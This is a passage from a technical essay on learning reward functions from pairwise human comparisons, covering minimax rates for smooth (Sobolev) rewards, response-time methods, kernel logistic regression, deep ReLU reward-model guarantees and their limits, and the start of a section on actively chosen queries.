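apart from the constant $2\nu$ in place of 1. The two norms are therefore equivalent, meaning that their ratio stays between two positive constants. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), a review, states the same result for functions on a bounded region.

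The constants matter in high dimensions. The values in Hu and Simchi-Levi imply that the ratio can vary by at most a factor of 2 when $d=2$ and $\nu=1$. When $d=768$ and $\nu=2.5$, a common default, the bound is about $10^{135}$. Since $s=\nu+d/2$, this default also assumes smoothness of order 386.5.

### A linear model with infinitely many features

A Sobolev reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, like a linear reward, but the sum is infinite:

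$$r(z)=\sum_{j=1}^\infty \theta_j\psi_j(z), \qquad \sum_{j=1}^\infty \frac{\theta_j^2}{\lambda_j}\le W^2 .$$

The features $\psi_j$ are waves in order of increasing frequency. The kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ decrease to zero, so the weights on high-frequency waves have to be small. The linear model instead limits the length of the whole weight vector, which restricts all features equally.

Counting waves gives the speed of the decrease. The number of waves with frequency at most $m$ is about $m^d$, so the $j$-th wave has frequency about $j^{1/d}$. Its Sobolev weight is about $j^{2s/d}$, and therefore

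$$\lambda_j \approx j^{-2s/d}.$$

If a learner keeps only the first $J$ features, the squared approximation error is at most $W^2\lambda_{J+1}$, as *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) explains for kernels in general. With $W=1$ this is about $J^{-2s/d}$. Estimating $J$ weights from $n$ comparisons adds an error of about $J/n$. The best number of features therefore grows with the amount of data. It is $J=n^{d/(2s+d)}$, which makes both errors about $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$.

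### Metric entropy and the minimax rate

This rate also follows from the size of the class. In the coordinates $\theta_j$, a Sobolev ball is an infinite-dimensional ellipsoid, as *Metric Entropy and Minimax Risk of Ellipsoids* (2025) describes it. For $W=1$, its $j$-th semi-axis has length about $j^{-s/d}$.

At resolution $\epsilon$ the axes shorter than $\epsilon$ hardly matter, because a single ball covers them. About $\epsilon^{-d/s}$ axes are longer than this. The covering number is easiest to compute for a box with the same semi-axes $\mu_j$, if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Side $j$ needs $\lceil\mu_j/\epsilon\rceil$ intervals, so the log covering number is $\sum_j\log\lceil\mu_j/\epsilon\rceil$, a formula that *Metric Entropy of Ellipsoids in Banach Spaces* (2025) proves. Most of the long axes are only a few times longer than $\epsilon$ and contribute a constant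 each. The ellipsoid has entropy of the same order:

$$\log N(\epsilon,\mathcal R)\approx \epsilon^{-d/s}.$$

For linear rewards the entropy was $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, which grows far more slowly as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

The general bound for infinite classes, $\log N(\epsilon,\mathcal R)/n+\epsilon$, is too crude here. Replacing the true reward with the centre of a ball costs only order $\epsilon^2$ on average, because the expected log-likelihood is flat at its maximum. A sharper argument uses this and gives an error of order

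$$\frac{\epsilon^{-d/s}}{n}+\epsilon^2 .$$

The two terms are equal when $\epsilon=n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, so the squared error is of order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

No estimator has a faster worst-case rate. To see why, we can divide the cube into cells of width $h$ and put a smooth bump of height about $h^s$ in each, with a random sign. Each bump has squared norm about $h^{2s}\cdot h^{d-2s}=h^d$, and there are $h^{-d}$ cells, so the total norm is bounded and all $2^{h^{-d}}$ combinations of signs belong to the class.

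About $nh^d$ comparisons involve a given cell, and only these give information about its sign. Each contributes information of order $h^{2s}$. If $h=n^{-1/(2s+d)}$, the total information about a sign is of order 1, which is too little to determine it reliably. The learner then makes an error of about $h^s$ in a fixed share of the cells, so its squared error is of order $h^{2s}=n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$.

For example, with $d=2$, $s=2$ and 1,000 comparisons, there are ten cells and the bumps are 0.1 high. Each comparison involves two responses, so each cell appears in about 200 comparisons. Reversing its bump changes the reward gap by at most 0.2 and the choice probability by at most 0.05. Over 200 comparisons, the expected number of wins changes by at most 10, while random variation in that number has a standard deviation of 7. Hu and colleagues use a similar construction, with unrelated values in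 different regions, for their lower bound on regret.

### The number of comparisons

The table sets all constants to 1 and gives the number of comparisons needed for a squared error of 0.01, which is a typical error of 0.1.

| Dimension $d$ | Order $s$ | Rate | Comparisons | Features $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $n^{-2/3}$ | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | $n^{-6/11}$ | about 4,600 | about 46 |
| 768 | 2 | $n^{-1/193}$ | about $10^{386}$ | about $10^{384}$ |

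The first two counts are too low. The large-sample formula for linear rewards gives a minimum of 4,000 comparisons, not 1,000, to estimate ten weights to this accuracy.

In the last row, $s$ is far below $d/2=384$, so the kernel theory does not apply. The lower bound still applies, because the argument with bumps works for any positive $s$. So if responses are spread across all 768 dimensions, two bounded derivatives barely help in the embedding space of even the smallest GPT-2. The problem can be much easier if the data lie on a surface of lower intrinsic dimension.

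The class contains very little when $s$ is above 384, although the rate is then faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and the formula requires fewer than 10,000 comparisons. With $s=385$ and $W$ just large enough to include a wave of ordinary height that repeats once along one coordinate, a wave that depends on two coordinates together can be at most about $10^{-57}$ times as high. A wave that repeats twice along a single coordinate must be smaller still. The reward is therefore in effect a sum of 768 functions, each a single wave in one coordinate. This is a linear model with 1,536 fixed features, and with constants set to 1 it requires about 150,000 comparisons.

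### The critical radius

The entropy argument treats the whole class at one resolution. A more flexible method asks how well the functions near the truth can fit pure noise. For a class $\mathcal F$ of differences between candidate functions and the true one, the localized Rademacher complexity is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\delta)=\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F,\ \|f\|\le\delta}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i f(z_i)\right|,$$

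where each $\xi_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and $\|f\|$ is the root of the average squared value of $f$. The critical radius $\delta_n$ is the smallest $\delta$ for which $\mathrm{Rad}_n(\delta)\le\delta^2$. An error larger than $\delta_n$ lowers the likelihood by more than the learner can gain from fitting noise, so the squared error is of order $\delta_n^2$.

In an RKHS the eigenvalues determine this radius. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (2022) quotes the bound

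$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\delta)\le W\sqrt{\frac2n\sum_{j=1}^\infty\min(\lambda_j,\delta^2)} .$$

If $\lambda_j=j^{-a}$ with $a>1$, about $\delta^{-2/a}$ eigenvalues are larger than $\delta^2$, and the sum is of order $\delta^{2-2/a}$. Setting the bound equal to $\delta^2$ gives

$$\delta_n^2\approx n^{-a/(a+1)}.$$

Setting $a=2s/d$ gives the Sobolev rate again. If only $m$ eigenvalues are non-zero, the sum is at most $m\delta^2$ and $\delta_n^2$ is of order $m/n$, the rate for a linear model. *Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming* (2010) derives both rates this way.

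The sum of the eigenvalues is finite when $s>d/2$, so $\delta_n^2$ is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$, as *Local Rademacher complexities* notes for kernels in general. Hu and colleagues contrast this with functions of limited differentiability, whose error they say only approaches $n^{-1/2}$ as the number of derivatives grows. The contrast is misleading because the kernel result concerns squared error and the other concerns error before squaring. For a class with $s$ just above $d/2$, both results give a squared error of about $n^{-1/2}$.

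Comparison data have the same rate. A comparison gives information about the gap $\sum_j\theta_j(\psi_j(z)-\psi_j(z'))$, which is linear in the feature differences. If both responses have the same overall distribution, the average squared size of these differences in any direction is at most four times that of the features, so the eigenvalues decrease at the same speed. This result relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap is a difference between two rewards. A learner who assumed only that the gap is a smooth function of the pair would have the rate for $2d$ dimensions, because a pair of responses has $2d$ coordinates. In the first row of the table, this would raise the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 10,000.

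The logistic curve affects only the constant, which is exponential in the largest reward gap, as in the linear model.

### What response times add

People usually choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this to remove most of the exponential factor. They rely on the EZ diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence at an average speed equal to the reward gap $\Delta$. The person chooses when the total reaches a barrier at $+1$ or $-1$. If $Y=\pm1$ is the choice and $T$ the time it takes, then

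$$P(Y=1)=\sigma(2\Delta),\qquad \mathbb E[T]=\frac{\tanh\Delta}{\Delta},\qquad \Delta=\frac{\mathbb E[Y]}{\mathbb E[T]} .$$

The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model with all rewards doubled. When $\Delta$ rises from 3 to 4, the probability of choosing the better response increases only from 99.75 to 99.97 percent, but the average time to choose falls by a quarter.

An obvious method is to estimate the average time $t(X)$ for each pair $X$, then choose the reward gap $r(X)$ that minimizes the average of $(Y-r(X)t(X))^2$. If the estimated time is 10 percent too low, the reward gap is then 11 percent too high. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimize the average of

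$$\big(Y-(T-\hat t(X))\,\tilde r(X)-r(X)\,\hat t(X)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat t$ is the estimated time and $\tilde r$ is a rough estimate of the reward gap, for instance from choices alone. Let $t^*$ and $r^*$ be the true values. With unlimited data and no restriction on $r$, the minimum is at

$$r = r^* + \frac{(t^*-\hat t)(r^*-\tilde r)}{\hat t}.$$

The errors in $\hat t$ and $\tilde r$ multiply, so if both are 10 percent too low, the result is off by only about 1 percent. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

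For linear rewards, the gain from response times depends on how strong the preferences are. If every pair has a gap of size 3, Sawarni and colleagues' formulas imply that choices alone need about 34 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. For general classes, Sawarni and colleagues bound the squared error by $\delta_n^2$ times a polynomial in the largest reward, plus terms for the errors in $\hat t$ and $\tilde r$ and for capping very long response times. Response times therefore improve the constant but not the exponent $2s/(2s+d)$. The error of $\tilde r$ can still contain an exponential factor if $\tilde r$ is estimated from choices alone. This error enters the bound at a higher power, so for $d=2$ and $s=2$ its contribution falls like $n^{-8/9}$, faster than the main term's $n^{-2/3}$.

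Their appendix misprints the critical radius for Sobolev classes, giving $\delta_n$ as $n^{-\alpha/(2(\alpha+1))}$ for eigenvalues that decrease like $j^{-1/\alpha}$. By the calculation above, this radius is correct for eigenvalues that decrease like $j^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha=2s/d$. For $j^{-1/\alpha}$ it should be $n^{-1/(2(\alpha+1))}$. For $d=2$ and $s=2$, the printed combination implies that a squared error of 0.01 takes a million comparisons, instead of the correct 1,000. The main theorem holds for any critical radius, so the mistake does not affect it.

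The appendix also gives $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ as the rate for the unsquared error in the estimated time, but this is the rate for the squared error. The correct rate is $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. The method requires the unsquared error to fall faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which means $s>d/2$. This is already an assumption of the kernel estimator.

A more serious problem is the time people take to read the options before they start to decide. The analysis subtracts this reading time from the recorded time, and Sawarni and colleagues claim that a small mistake in it has only a higher-order effect. But the mistake changes both $T$ and $\hat t$, so it cancels in $T-\hat t$, which therefore can't correct for it. The estimated gap becomes $r^*t^*/(t^*+e)$, where $e$ is the mistake, so the error is first-order in $e$. The relative error is largest for strong preferences, because their decision times are shortest. For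 long text responses, where reading probably takes most of the recorded time, this could remove much of the benefit.

Sawarni and colleagues ran three kinds of experiment, all with choices and response times simulated from the diffusion model. With linear rewards in 5 and 10 dimensions, the error from using choices alone grew rapidly as the rewards became larger, and the orthogonal loss gave the smallest error. They then used random neural networks with ten inputs as the true rewards. In one version they varied the height of the barrier, which controls how much evidence a person needs before choosing, and trained on 2,000 pairs.

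| Barrier | Squared error, choices only | Squared error, simple time loss | Squared error, orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |

The orthogonal loss's advantage over the simple time loss was much smaller for decisions. At a barrier of 2.5, regret was 0.38 with choices only, 0.32 with the simple loss and 0.31 with the orthogonal loss. The simple loss was very slightly better than the orthogonal loss at two of the eleven barrier heights.

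The last experiment used images and prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples. An existing reward model, PickScore, supplied the true rewards, and the learner was a neural network that took 1,024-dimensional embeddings of the prompt and the image. The orthogonal loss again had the lowest squared error and regret. Because the simulated people followed the diffusion model of response times exactly and needed no reading time, the experiments do not test whether real response times carry the same information. They also used linear models and neural networks, not Sobolev classes, so they do not test the rate $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$.

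## Fitting smooth rewards with kernels and neural networks

The minimax rate limits how well any estimator can learn a Sobolev reward. Kernel logistic regression is the most direct way to compute an estimator that reaches this limit. It searches the whole RKHS and penalizes the norm:

$$\min_r\; \sum_{i=1}^n \log\!\big(1+e^{-(r(z_i)-r(z_i'))}\big) + \frac{\tau}{2}\|r\|^2 .$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of the chosen response, $z_i'$ is the embedding of the rejected one, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

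### From infinitely many weights to $n$ coefficients

In an RKHS, the gap $r(z_i)-r(z_i')$ is the inner product of $r$ with the function $g_i = k(z_i,\cdot)-k(z_i',\cdot)$. Any reward is therefore a weighted sum of the $g_i$ plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder changes no gap in the data but adds to the norm, so the best reward has none:

$$\hat r = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, g_i .$$

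This is the representer theorem. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, write the inner products of the $g_i$ as a "dueling kernel",

$$K_{ij} = k(z_i,z_j)+k(z_i',z_j')-k(z_i,z_j')-k(z_i',z_j).$$

The fitted gaps are the entries of $K\alpha$, and the squared norm is $\alpha^\top K\alpha$, so the problem is convex with $n$ unknowns. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha_i = (1-\hat p_i)/\tau$, where $\hat p_i$ is the fitted probability of the choice the person made. The choices with the lowest fitted probability therefore get the largest coefficients, and no coefficient exceeds $1/\tau$.

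*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) prints the penalty as $\frac\tau2\|\alpha\|^2$ instead. This changes the estimator by increasing the penalty on rough rewards relative to smooth ones.

### Three comparisons on a line

Suppose responses differ only in length, in hundreds of words, and the kernel is $e^{-|z-z'|}$. A person picks 2 over 1, then 3 over 2, then 3 over 4. The matrix is

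$$K \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.26 & -0.40 & 0.15\\ -0.40 & 1.26 & 0.40\\ 0.15 & 0.40 & 1.26\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry for the last two comparisons is positive because both favour length 3. The entry for the first two is negative because length 2 wins one and loses the other.

With $\tau=1$ the coefficients are about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.34, and the fitted rewards are:

| Length | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
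|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.31 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.55 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The person never saw a response of length 2.5, but its reward falls between those of its neighbours. If the reward is linear in length, the maximum likelihood weight is $\log 2$, which predicts that a response of length 4 beats one of length 3 two times out of three.

The kernel model also extrapolates poorly. The kernel falls to zero with distance from the data, so the reward does too, and length 6 scores higher than length 4. Optimizing a policy for this reward would favor 600 words over 400, although the only evidence about long responses was that 400 words was too long.

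The fitted probability that 3 beats 4 is 52 percent with $\tau=10$, 66 percent with $\tau=1$ and 90 percent with $\tau=0.1$. It approaches 100 percent as $\tau$ goes to zero, because the RKHS contains functions that rank all three pairs correctly by arbitrarily large margins. If the person sees the last pair again and picks 4, the probability with $\tau=1$ drops from 66 to 53 percent. It stays above one half because the choice of 3 over 2 also counts in favour of 3.

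### Choosing the penalty and computing the fit

In the coordinates of the kernel's features, the penalty multiplies the estimated weight on feature $j$ by about

$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+4\tau/n},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the eigenvalue for feature differences and the 4 comes from the slope of the logistic curve at zero. Smooth features have large eigenvalues and keep nearly all their weight, while rough features lose nearly all of it. A larger $\tau$ therefore increases bias and reduces variance. The squared bias is of order $\tau/n$. About $(\tau/n)^{-d/(2s)}$ features survive, and each adds about $1/n$ to the variance. The two errors are equal when $\tau$ is of order $n^{d/(2s+d)}$, which gives the minimax rate. Since nobody knows $s$ in practice, one would choose $\tau$ by testing several values on held-out comparisons.

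The main drawback is the computation and memory required. The matrix $K$ has $n^2$ entries, and standard solvers take on the order of $n^3$ operations. *Scalable Kernel Logistic Regression with Nyström Approximation* (Martín-Baos, García-Ródenas and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual practical limit at around 10,000 samples. With 200,000 comparisons, storing $K$ would take 320 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry.

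The Nyström method approximates the kernel matrix from the columns for a small set of landmark points. Martín-Baos and colleagues used it to model people's choice of transport from more than 200,000 observations, and got the best results when they picked landmarks by k-means clustering. A smooth reward in low dimension should need few landmarks. With $d=2$, $s=2$ and 200,000 comparisons, the formula from the previous section implies that only about 58 features matter. The low rank of the Nyström approximation is unrelated to low-rank rewards across users.

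### How ReLU networks represent a smooth reward

Most reward models are neural networks. A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function $\max(0,u)$, applied to each coordinate, so its output is piecewise linear. Depth lets it produce many pieces cheaply. Take the tent function $T$, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. A layer with a few units can compute it, and applying it $m$ times gives a zigzag $T^m$ with $2^m$ pieces. The sum

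$$z-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{T^m(z)}{4^m}$$

differs from $z^2$ by at most $4^{-(M+1)}$, which is 1/4096 for $M=5$. Squares give products, because $uv=\frac12\big((u+v)^2-u^2-v^2\big)$, and products give polynomials. Finally, a smooth reward is close to a polynomial on each cell of a fine grid.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, apply a result of this type to rewards of Hölder order $\beta$. If the width is proportional to $M_1\log M_1$ and the depth to $M_2\log M_2$, the approximation error is at most of order

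$$(M_1M_2)^{-2\beta/d}.$$

This is the accuracy of polynomials on a grid with $(M_1M_2)^2$ cells. Doubling $M_2$ cuts the bound by 75 percent when $d=2$ and $\beta=2$, but by only 24 percent when $d=10$. Doubling $M_1$ has the same effect on the bound but adds more weights, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width and linearly with depth. Luo and colleagues therefore keep the width fixed and let the depth grow with $n$.

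### A guarantee for deep reward models

In their setting, each comparison involves two responses from a finite set, and every pair is common enough in the data to keep the comparison graph well connected. For each response, the reward is a bounded Hölder function of the prompt. The learner maximizes the likelihood over ReLU networks whose depth is of order $n^{d/(2d+4\beta)}$, up to a logarithm. Luo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared error is at most of order

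$$n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}(\log n)^2+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The exponent in this rate is half the minimax exponent. With $d=2$, $\beta=2$ and constants set to 1, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes a million comparisons at this rate, compared with 1,000 at the minimax rate.

The slower rate comes from the proof rather than the networks. The proof bounds the gap between observed and expected likelihood for all networks at once, which gives an error of order $\sqrt{\text{complexity}/n}$. The bound also grows in proportion to the approximation error, although the actual effect is of the order of the square of that error. A localized argument like the one in the previous section would square both terms, and the same network would then reach the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors.

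*Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) obtains the minimax exponent for ReLU networks, although the networks estimate the long-term value of actions from numerical rewards. The paper also lists stronger assumptions that nearly remove the dependence on dimension. Under a Barron condition, which limits the high-frequency part of the function's Fourier transform, the exponent is $(d+2)/(2d+2)$, slightly above one half in any dimension.

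The network prescribed by the theorem is also far too large to build. For $d=10$, $\beta=2$ and 16,384 comparisons, the formulas give a width of 1,026,000 and a depth of 48,384 layers. They describe how depth should grow with data, but can't be used to choose the size of a real reward model.

### When the best response is clearly best

A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward can be right even if the estimate is inaccurate, as long as the best response is well ahead. Luo and colleagues express this as a margin condition. For any alternative response and any $t<\frac12$, the share of prompts on which the best response beats the alternative with probability at most $\frac12+t$ must be no more than

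$$c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)} .$$

A larger $\alpha$ means fewer near-ties. If there are two responses and the winning probability is spread evenly between one half and one, the share of near-ties is $2t$, so the condition holds with $\alpha=\frac12$ and $c=2$.

Let $e$ be the squared error of the estimated reward. The proof bounds the regret (here, the average loss per prompt) by splitting prompts according to whether the best response leads by more than some threshold $h$. Prompts with a smaller lead lose at most $h$ each, and the margin condition makes them rare, so together they contribute regret of order $h^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. On the other prompts, the policy chooses the wrong response only if the estimation error exceeds $h$, which by Markov's inequality happens on a fraction of prompts of order at most $e/h^2$. Choosing $h$ to balance the two terms gives regret of order $e^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$.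 Without the margin condition, the same argument gives $e^{1/3}$.

A more direct argument improves on both results. If the policy picks the wrong response, that response's estimated reward is at least as high as the best response's, so the true loss is at most the sum of the two estimation errors. Averaging over prompts gives regret of order $e^{1/2}$ with no margin condition, and adding the condition gives $e^{1/(2-\alpha)}$. The table shows the regret for a squared error of 0.01, with constants set to 1.

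| $\alpha$ | Bound of Luo and colleagues | Direct argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.015 |

Their margin theorem therefore improves on the simple bound $e^{1/2}$ only when $\alpha$ is above one half. This looseness compounds with the slow rate for $e$. With $d=10$, $\beta=2$ and $\alpha=\frac12$, halving their bound on regret takes 16,384 times as many comparisons, while halving the bound from the minimax rate and the direct argument takes 38 times as many.

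Clear preferences make it easier to choose a good response from a given reward estimate, but they can make the estimate less accurate. The constant in Luo and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with the reward range, as it does for linear rewards. For this reason, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, advise comparing responses with similar rewards. Following this advice does not sacrifice the benefit of clear preferences, because $\alpha$ depends on how far the best response is ahead, not on which pairs people judge. Deleting near-ties from a dataset therefore does not improve $\alpha$, although Luo and colleagues suggest that filtering out ambiguous comparisons may be necessary.

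### The simulations

Luo and colleagues simulated prompts as random points in a ten-dimensional cube, each with two possible responses. One response had reward $2\sin(4w^\top\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ takes the sine of each coordinate and $w$ is random, and the other had the negative of this. They trained on 16,384 comparisons, validated on 8,192, and tested on 16,384, repeating each setting 50 times.

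In the first experiment, network widths ranged from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. Regret fell as networks grew, then rose again for the largest ones, and a broad range of sizes did almost equally well. The same pattern appeared with the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one, and with two other reward functions. These results are consistent with the trade-off between approximation and estimation error, but the experiment did not test the rate because the number of comparisons was fixed. The reward is also easier to learn than most ten-dimensional functions because it depends only on a single weighted sum of the inputs.

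In the second experiment, Luo and colleagues used a network of depth 4 and width 64. They replaced the true choice probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 in a share of the training and validation comparisons that ranged from 10 to 80 percent. Regret rose and became more variable as this share grew. They plotted the regret in both experiments but did not state the values.

The result shows the harm from noisy labels, but not the effect of real near-ties. A person who is nearly indifferent gives accurate information that two rewards are close, whereas the simulated noise also hid strong preferences. With 80 percent noise, the average choice probability is a fifth as far from one half as it would be without noise, so detecting a preference takes about 25 times as many comparisons.

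### Intrinsic dimension

All these rates get worse quickly as $d$ grows, but the effective dimension can be much smaller than $d$ if the data lie near a surface of low dimension $d_0$. A curled sheet of paper, for example, is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. Covering such a surface with cells of width $h$ takes about $h^{-d_0}$ cells rather than $h^{-d}$. A network can take advantage of this even when the surface is not specified in advance, by approximating the reward separately on small, nearly flat patches.

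Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) gave an early guarantee of this kind for preference data in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They study off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by one policy to estimate how much reward another would earn. They estimate the reward by fitting a ReLU network to people's choices by maximum likelihood. They then use a second network to estimate the policy's value, working backwards from the last time step and adding each step's estimated reward to the estimated value of what follows.

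Each choice is between two sampled options and a fixed reference option with reward zero. The reference determines the reward's additive constant, which ordinary comparisons leave undetermined. This constant is needed because a policy's value depends on absolute rewards.

The manifold assumption has two parts. States and actions lie on a closed, bounded surface of dimension $d_0$, and the surface has positive reach. The reach measures how sharply the surface bends or how closely it approaches itself, and for a circle it equals the radius. If the value functions have smoothness $a$ and the learner observes $N$ transitions between states, the part of the error that comes from learning the transitions is of order

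$$N^{-a/(2a+d_0)}+\sqrt{d/N},$$

up to logarithms and factors for the number of steps and for the mismatch between the two policies. The number of coordinates $d$ appears only in the second term, which falls quickly. Errors in the estimated reward add a separate term and do not multiply this one.

The bound on the reward itself is less convincing. Li and colleagues assume that the reward is a smooth function of $q$ smooth features, and they state a squared error of order $n^{-2s/(2s+2q)}$, which does not depend on $d_0$. If the features are unknown, the rate has to depend on $d_0$. Any smooth reward has the required form with $q=1$, because the reward itself can serve as the single feature, so the stated rate would be faster than the minimax rate whenever $d_0$ is above 2. This contradiction does not arise if the features are known.

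For text, replacing $d$ with $d_0$ can reduce the predicted number of comparisons from an impossible number to a practical one. With two derivatives, a squared error of 0.01 takes about $10^{386}$ comparisons when $d=768$ and about 10 million when $d_0=10$.

Li and colleagues support the assumption by citing studies that found a low intrinsic dimension in pretrained language models. These studies measure how few directions in weight space fine-tuning needs, not the dimension of the surface on which embeddings lie. As stated, the guarantee of Luo and colleagues does not cover prompts that all lie on a surface of low dimension $d_0$, because it assumes that prompts have a density over the whole $d$-dimensional cube.

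### From these networks to language-model reward models

The networks in these theorems differ from the ones people train in practice. The proofs assume that rewards are bounded, that the likelihood is maximized exactly, and that the inputs stay fixed during training.

Exact fitting is the easiest assumption to relax. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect training to reach the global minimum of the loss, and their theorem accounts for the gap between the loss reached and that minimum. The guarantee holds as long as the gap is no larger than the statistical error, although a developer usually cannot check this because the minimum is unknown. Another option is to use a very wide network. If its weights stay close to their starting values, its output is nearly linear in the change in weights, and *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) shows that the resulting features define a kernel on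 pairs of responses. This connects the network to kernel logistic regression, which is convex. But the features hardly change in such a network, whereas fine-tuning a language model can change them considerably.

The assumption that rewards are bounded is harder to drop, because of the constant that grows exponentially with the bound. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether squared error is the right target when people provide only comparisons, since it is unclear that a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. It instead measures the error in predicted pairwise wins, which stays between 0 and 1 however large the rewards are. This is enough for picking the best of several responses, but the usual penalized training objective also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

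Treating the inputs as fixed is reasonable for some reward models. Sun and colleagues assume a known embedding of the prompt and response and train a small network on top of it. In the best case, their bound has the minimax exponent $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$. They conclude that the estimate converges to the true reward up to a single additive constant, but this requires comparisons between responses to different prompts.

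The embedding may omit something people care about. Some models, including the one in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026), compensate by adding a separate score for each item to the effect of its features. This works only for items people have already compared.

Developers often train the language model's own layers along with the final ones, so the embedding changes with the data. None of these proofs covers that case, because they assume the reward is smooth in a fixed embedding space. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) comes closer in architecture. It gives approximation and estimation results for a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, but only for rewards with a special nested structure.

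The theorem of Luo and colleagues assumes a finite set of responses, which is a more basic obstacle to applying it to free-form text. Their proof covers the network class with a separate subnetwork for each response, so it does not use similarities between responses. The error bound is inversely proportional to the connectivity of the comparison graph, which is at most $2/(|A|-1)$ for $|A|$ responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, which makes the bound too large to be useful. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the reward on a joint embedding of the prompt and response.

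The step from reward error to regret depends only on the size of the error, so it applies to any reward model, including a fine-tuned language model. But that error covers all the responses the policy may choose from, and a test on held-out comparisons measures it only on the responses people compared.

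## Learning when the system chooses what to ask

The bounds for smooth rewards so far assume that the pairs people compare do not depend on their earlier answers. A system in use can choose each pair in light of those answers, and it has a reason to, because every poor response it shows costs something. Leaving out the prompt, let $y^*$ be the best response and $y_t, y_t'$ the pair shown in round $t$. The regret after $T$ rounds is

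$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(r(y^*)-\frac{r(y_t)+r(y_t')}{2}\Big).$$

Kayal and colleagues replace the lost reward with the probability of losing to $y^*$, minus one half, which changes the total only by a constant factor. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round approaches zero.

### Why covering numbers are not enough

Suppose that one of 1,000 responses has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the system doesn't know which one is good. The class contains 1,000 functions, so $\log|\mathcal R|$ is only 6.9. Predicting zero reward for every response gives an average squared error of 0.001 without any data. But this prediction doesn't help find the good response, and even with exact scores the system would have to try about 500 responses on average.

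Bounds based on covering numbers limit the error only on pairs that resemble the data, and a system that picks its own queries moves away from those pairs. Its choices also depend on the noise in earlier answers, so concentration inequalities for independent samples don't apply directly.

### Eluder dimension and information gain

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how many queries in a row can have answers that the earlier answers don't predict. At precision $\epsilon$, a query is independent of the earlier ones if two rewards in the class differ by more than $\epsilon$ on it, even though their squared differences on the earlier queries sum to at most $\epsilon^2$. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal R,\epsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every query is independent of its predecessors, at precision $\epsilon$ or some coarser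 precision. In the example it is 999, because the learner may not know which response is good until only one candidate is left.

An optimistic learner keeps every reward function that fits the data well enough and picks the response with the highest reward under any of them. If the true reward is among them, the loss in a round is at most their disagreement about that response. The covering number determines how many functions the learner has to keep, and the eluder dimension limits how often they can disagree by a lot. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is therefore at most of order

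$$\sqrt{T\,\dim_E(\mathcal R,\epsilon)\,\log N(\epsilon,\mathcal R)}$$

for a small enough $\epsilon$. Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits*, prove a version with $\epsilon=T^{-2}$ for numerical rewards. They let people give too much or too little weight to rare outcomes, but this changes only constants. For linear rewards, the eluder dimension and the log covering number are both of order $d\log T$, which gives regret of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms.

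If the class contains all continuous rewards, the eluder dimension can be infinite, since some continuous function is zero at every earlier query and large at the next. A bound on the RKHS norm prevents this, and the information gain shows by how much. For a kernel with matrix $K_T$ on $T$ queries, the information gain is

$$\Gamma_\rho(T)=\max\;\tfrac12\log\det\big(I+\rho^{-1}K_T\big),$$

where the maximum is over all choices of the $T$ queries. It equals the most that $T$ observations with noise variance $\rho$ can reveal about a random function with that kernel as its covariance.

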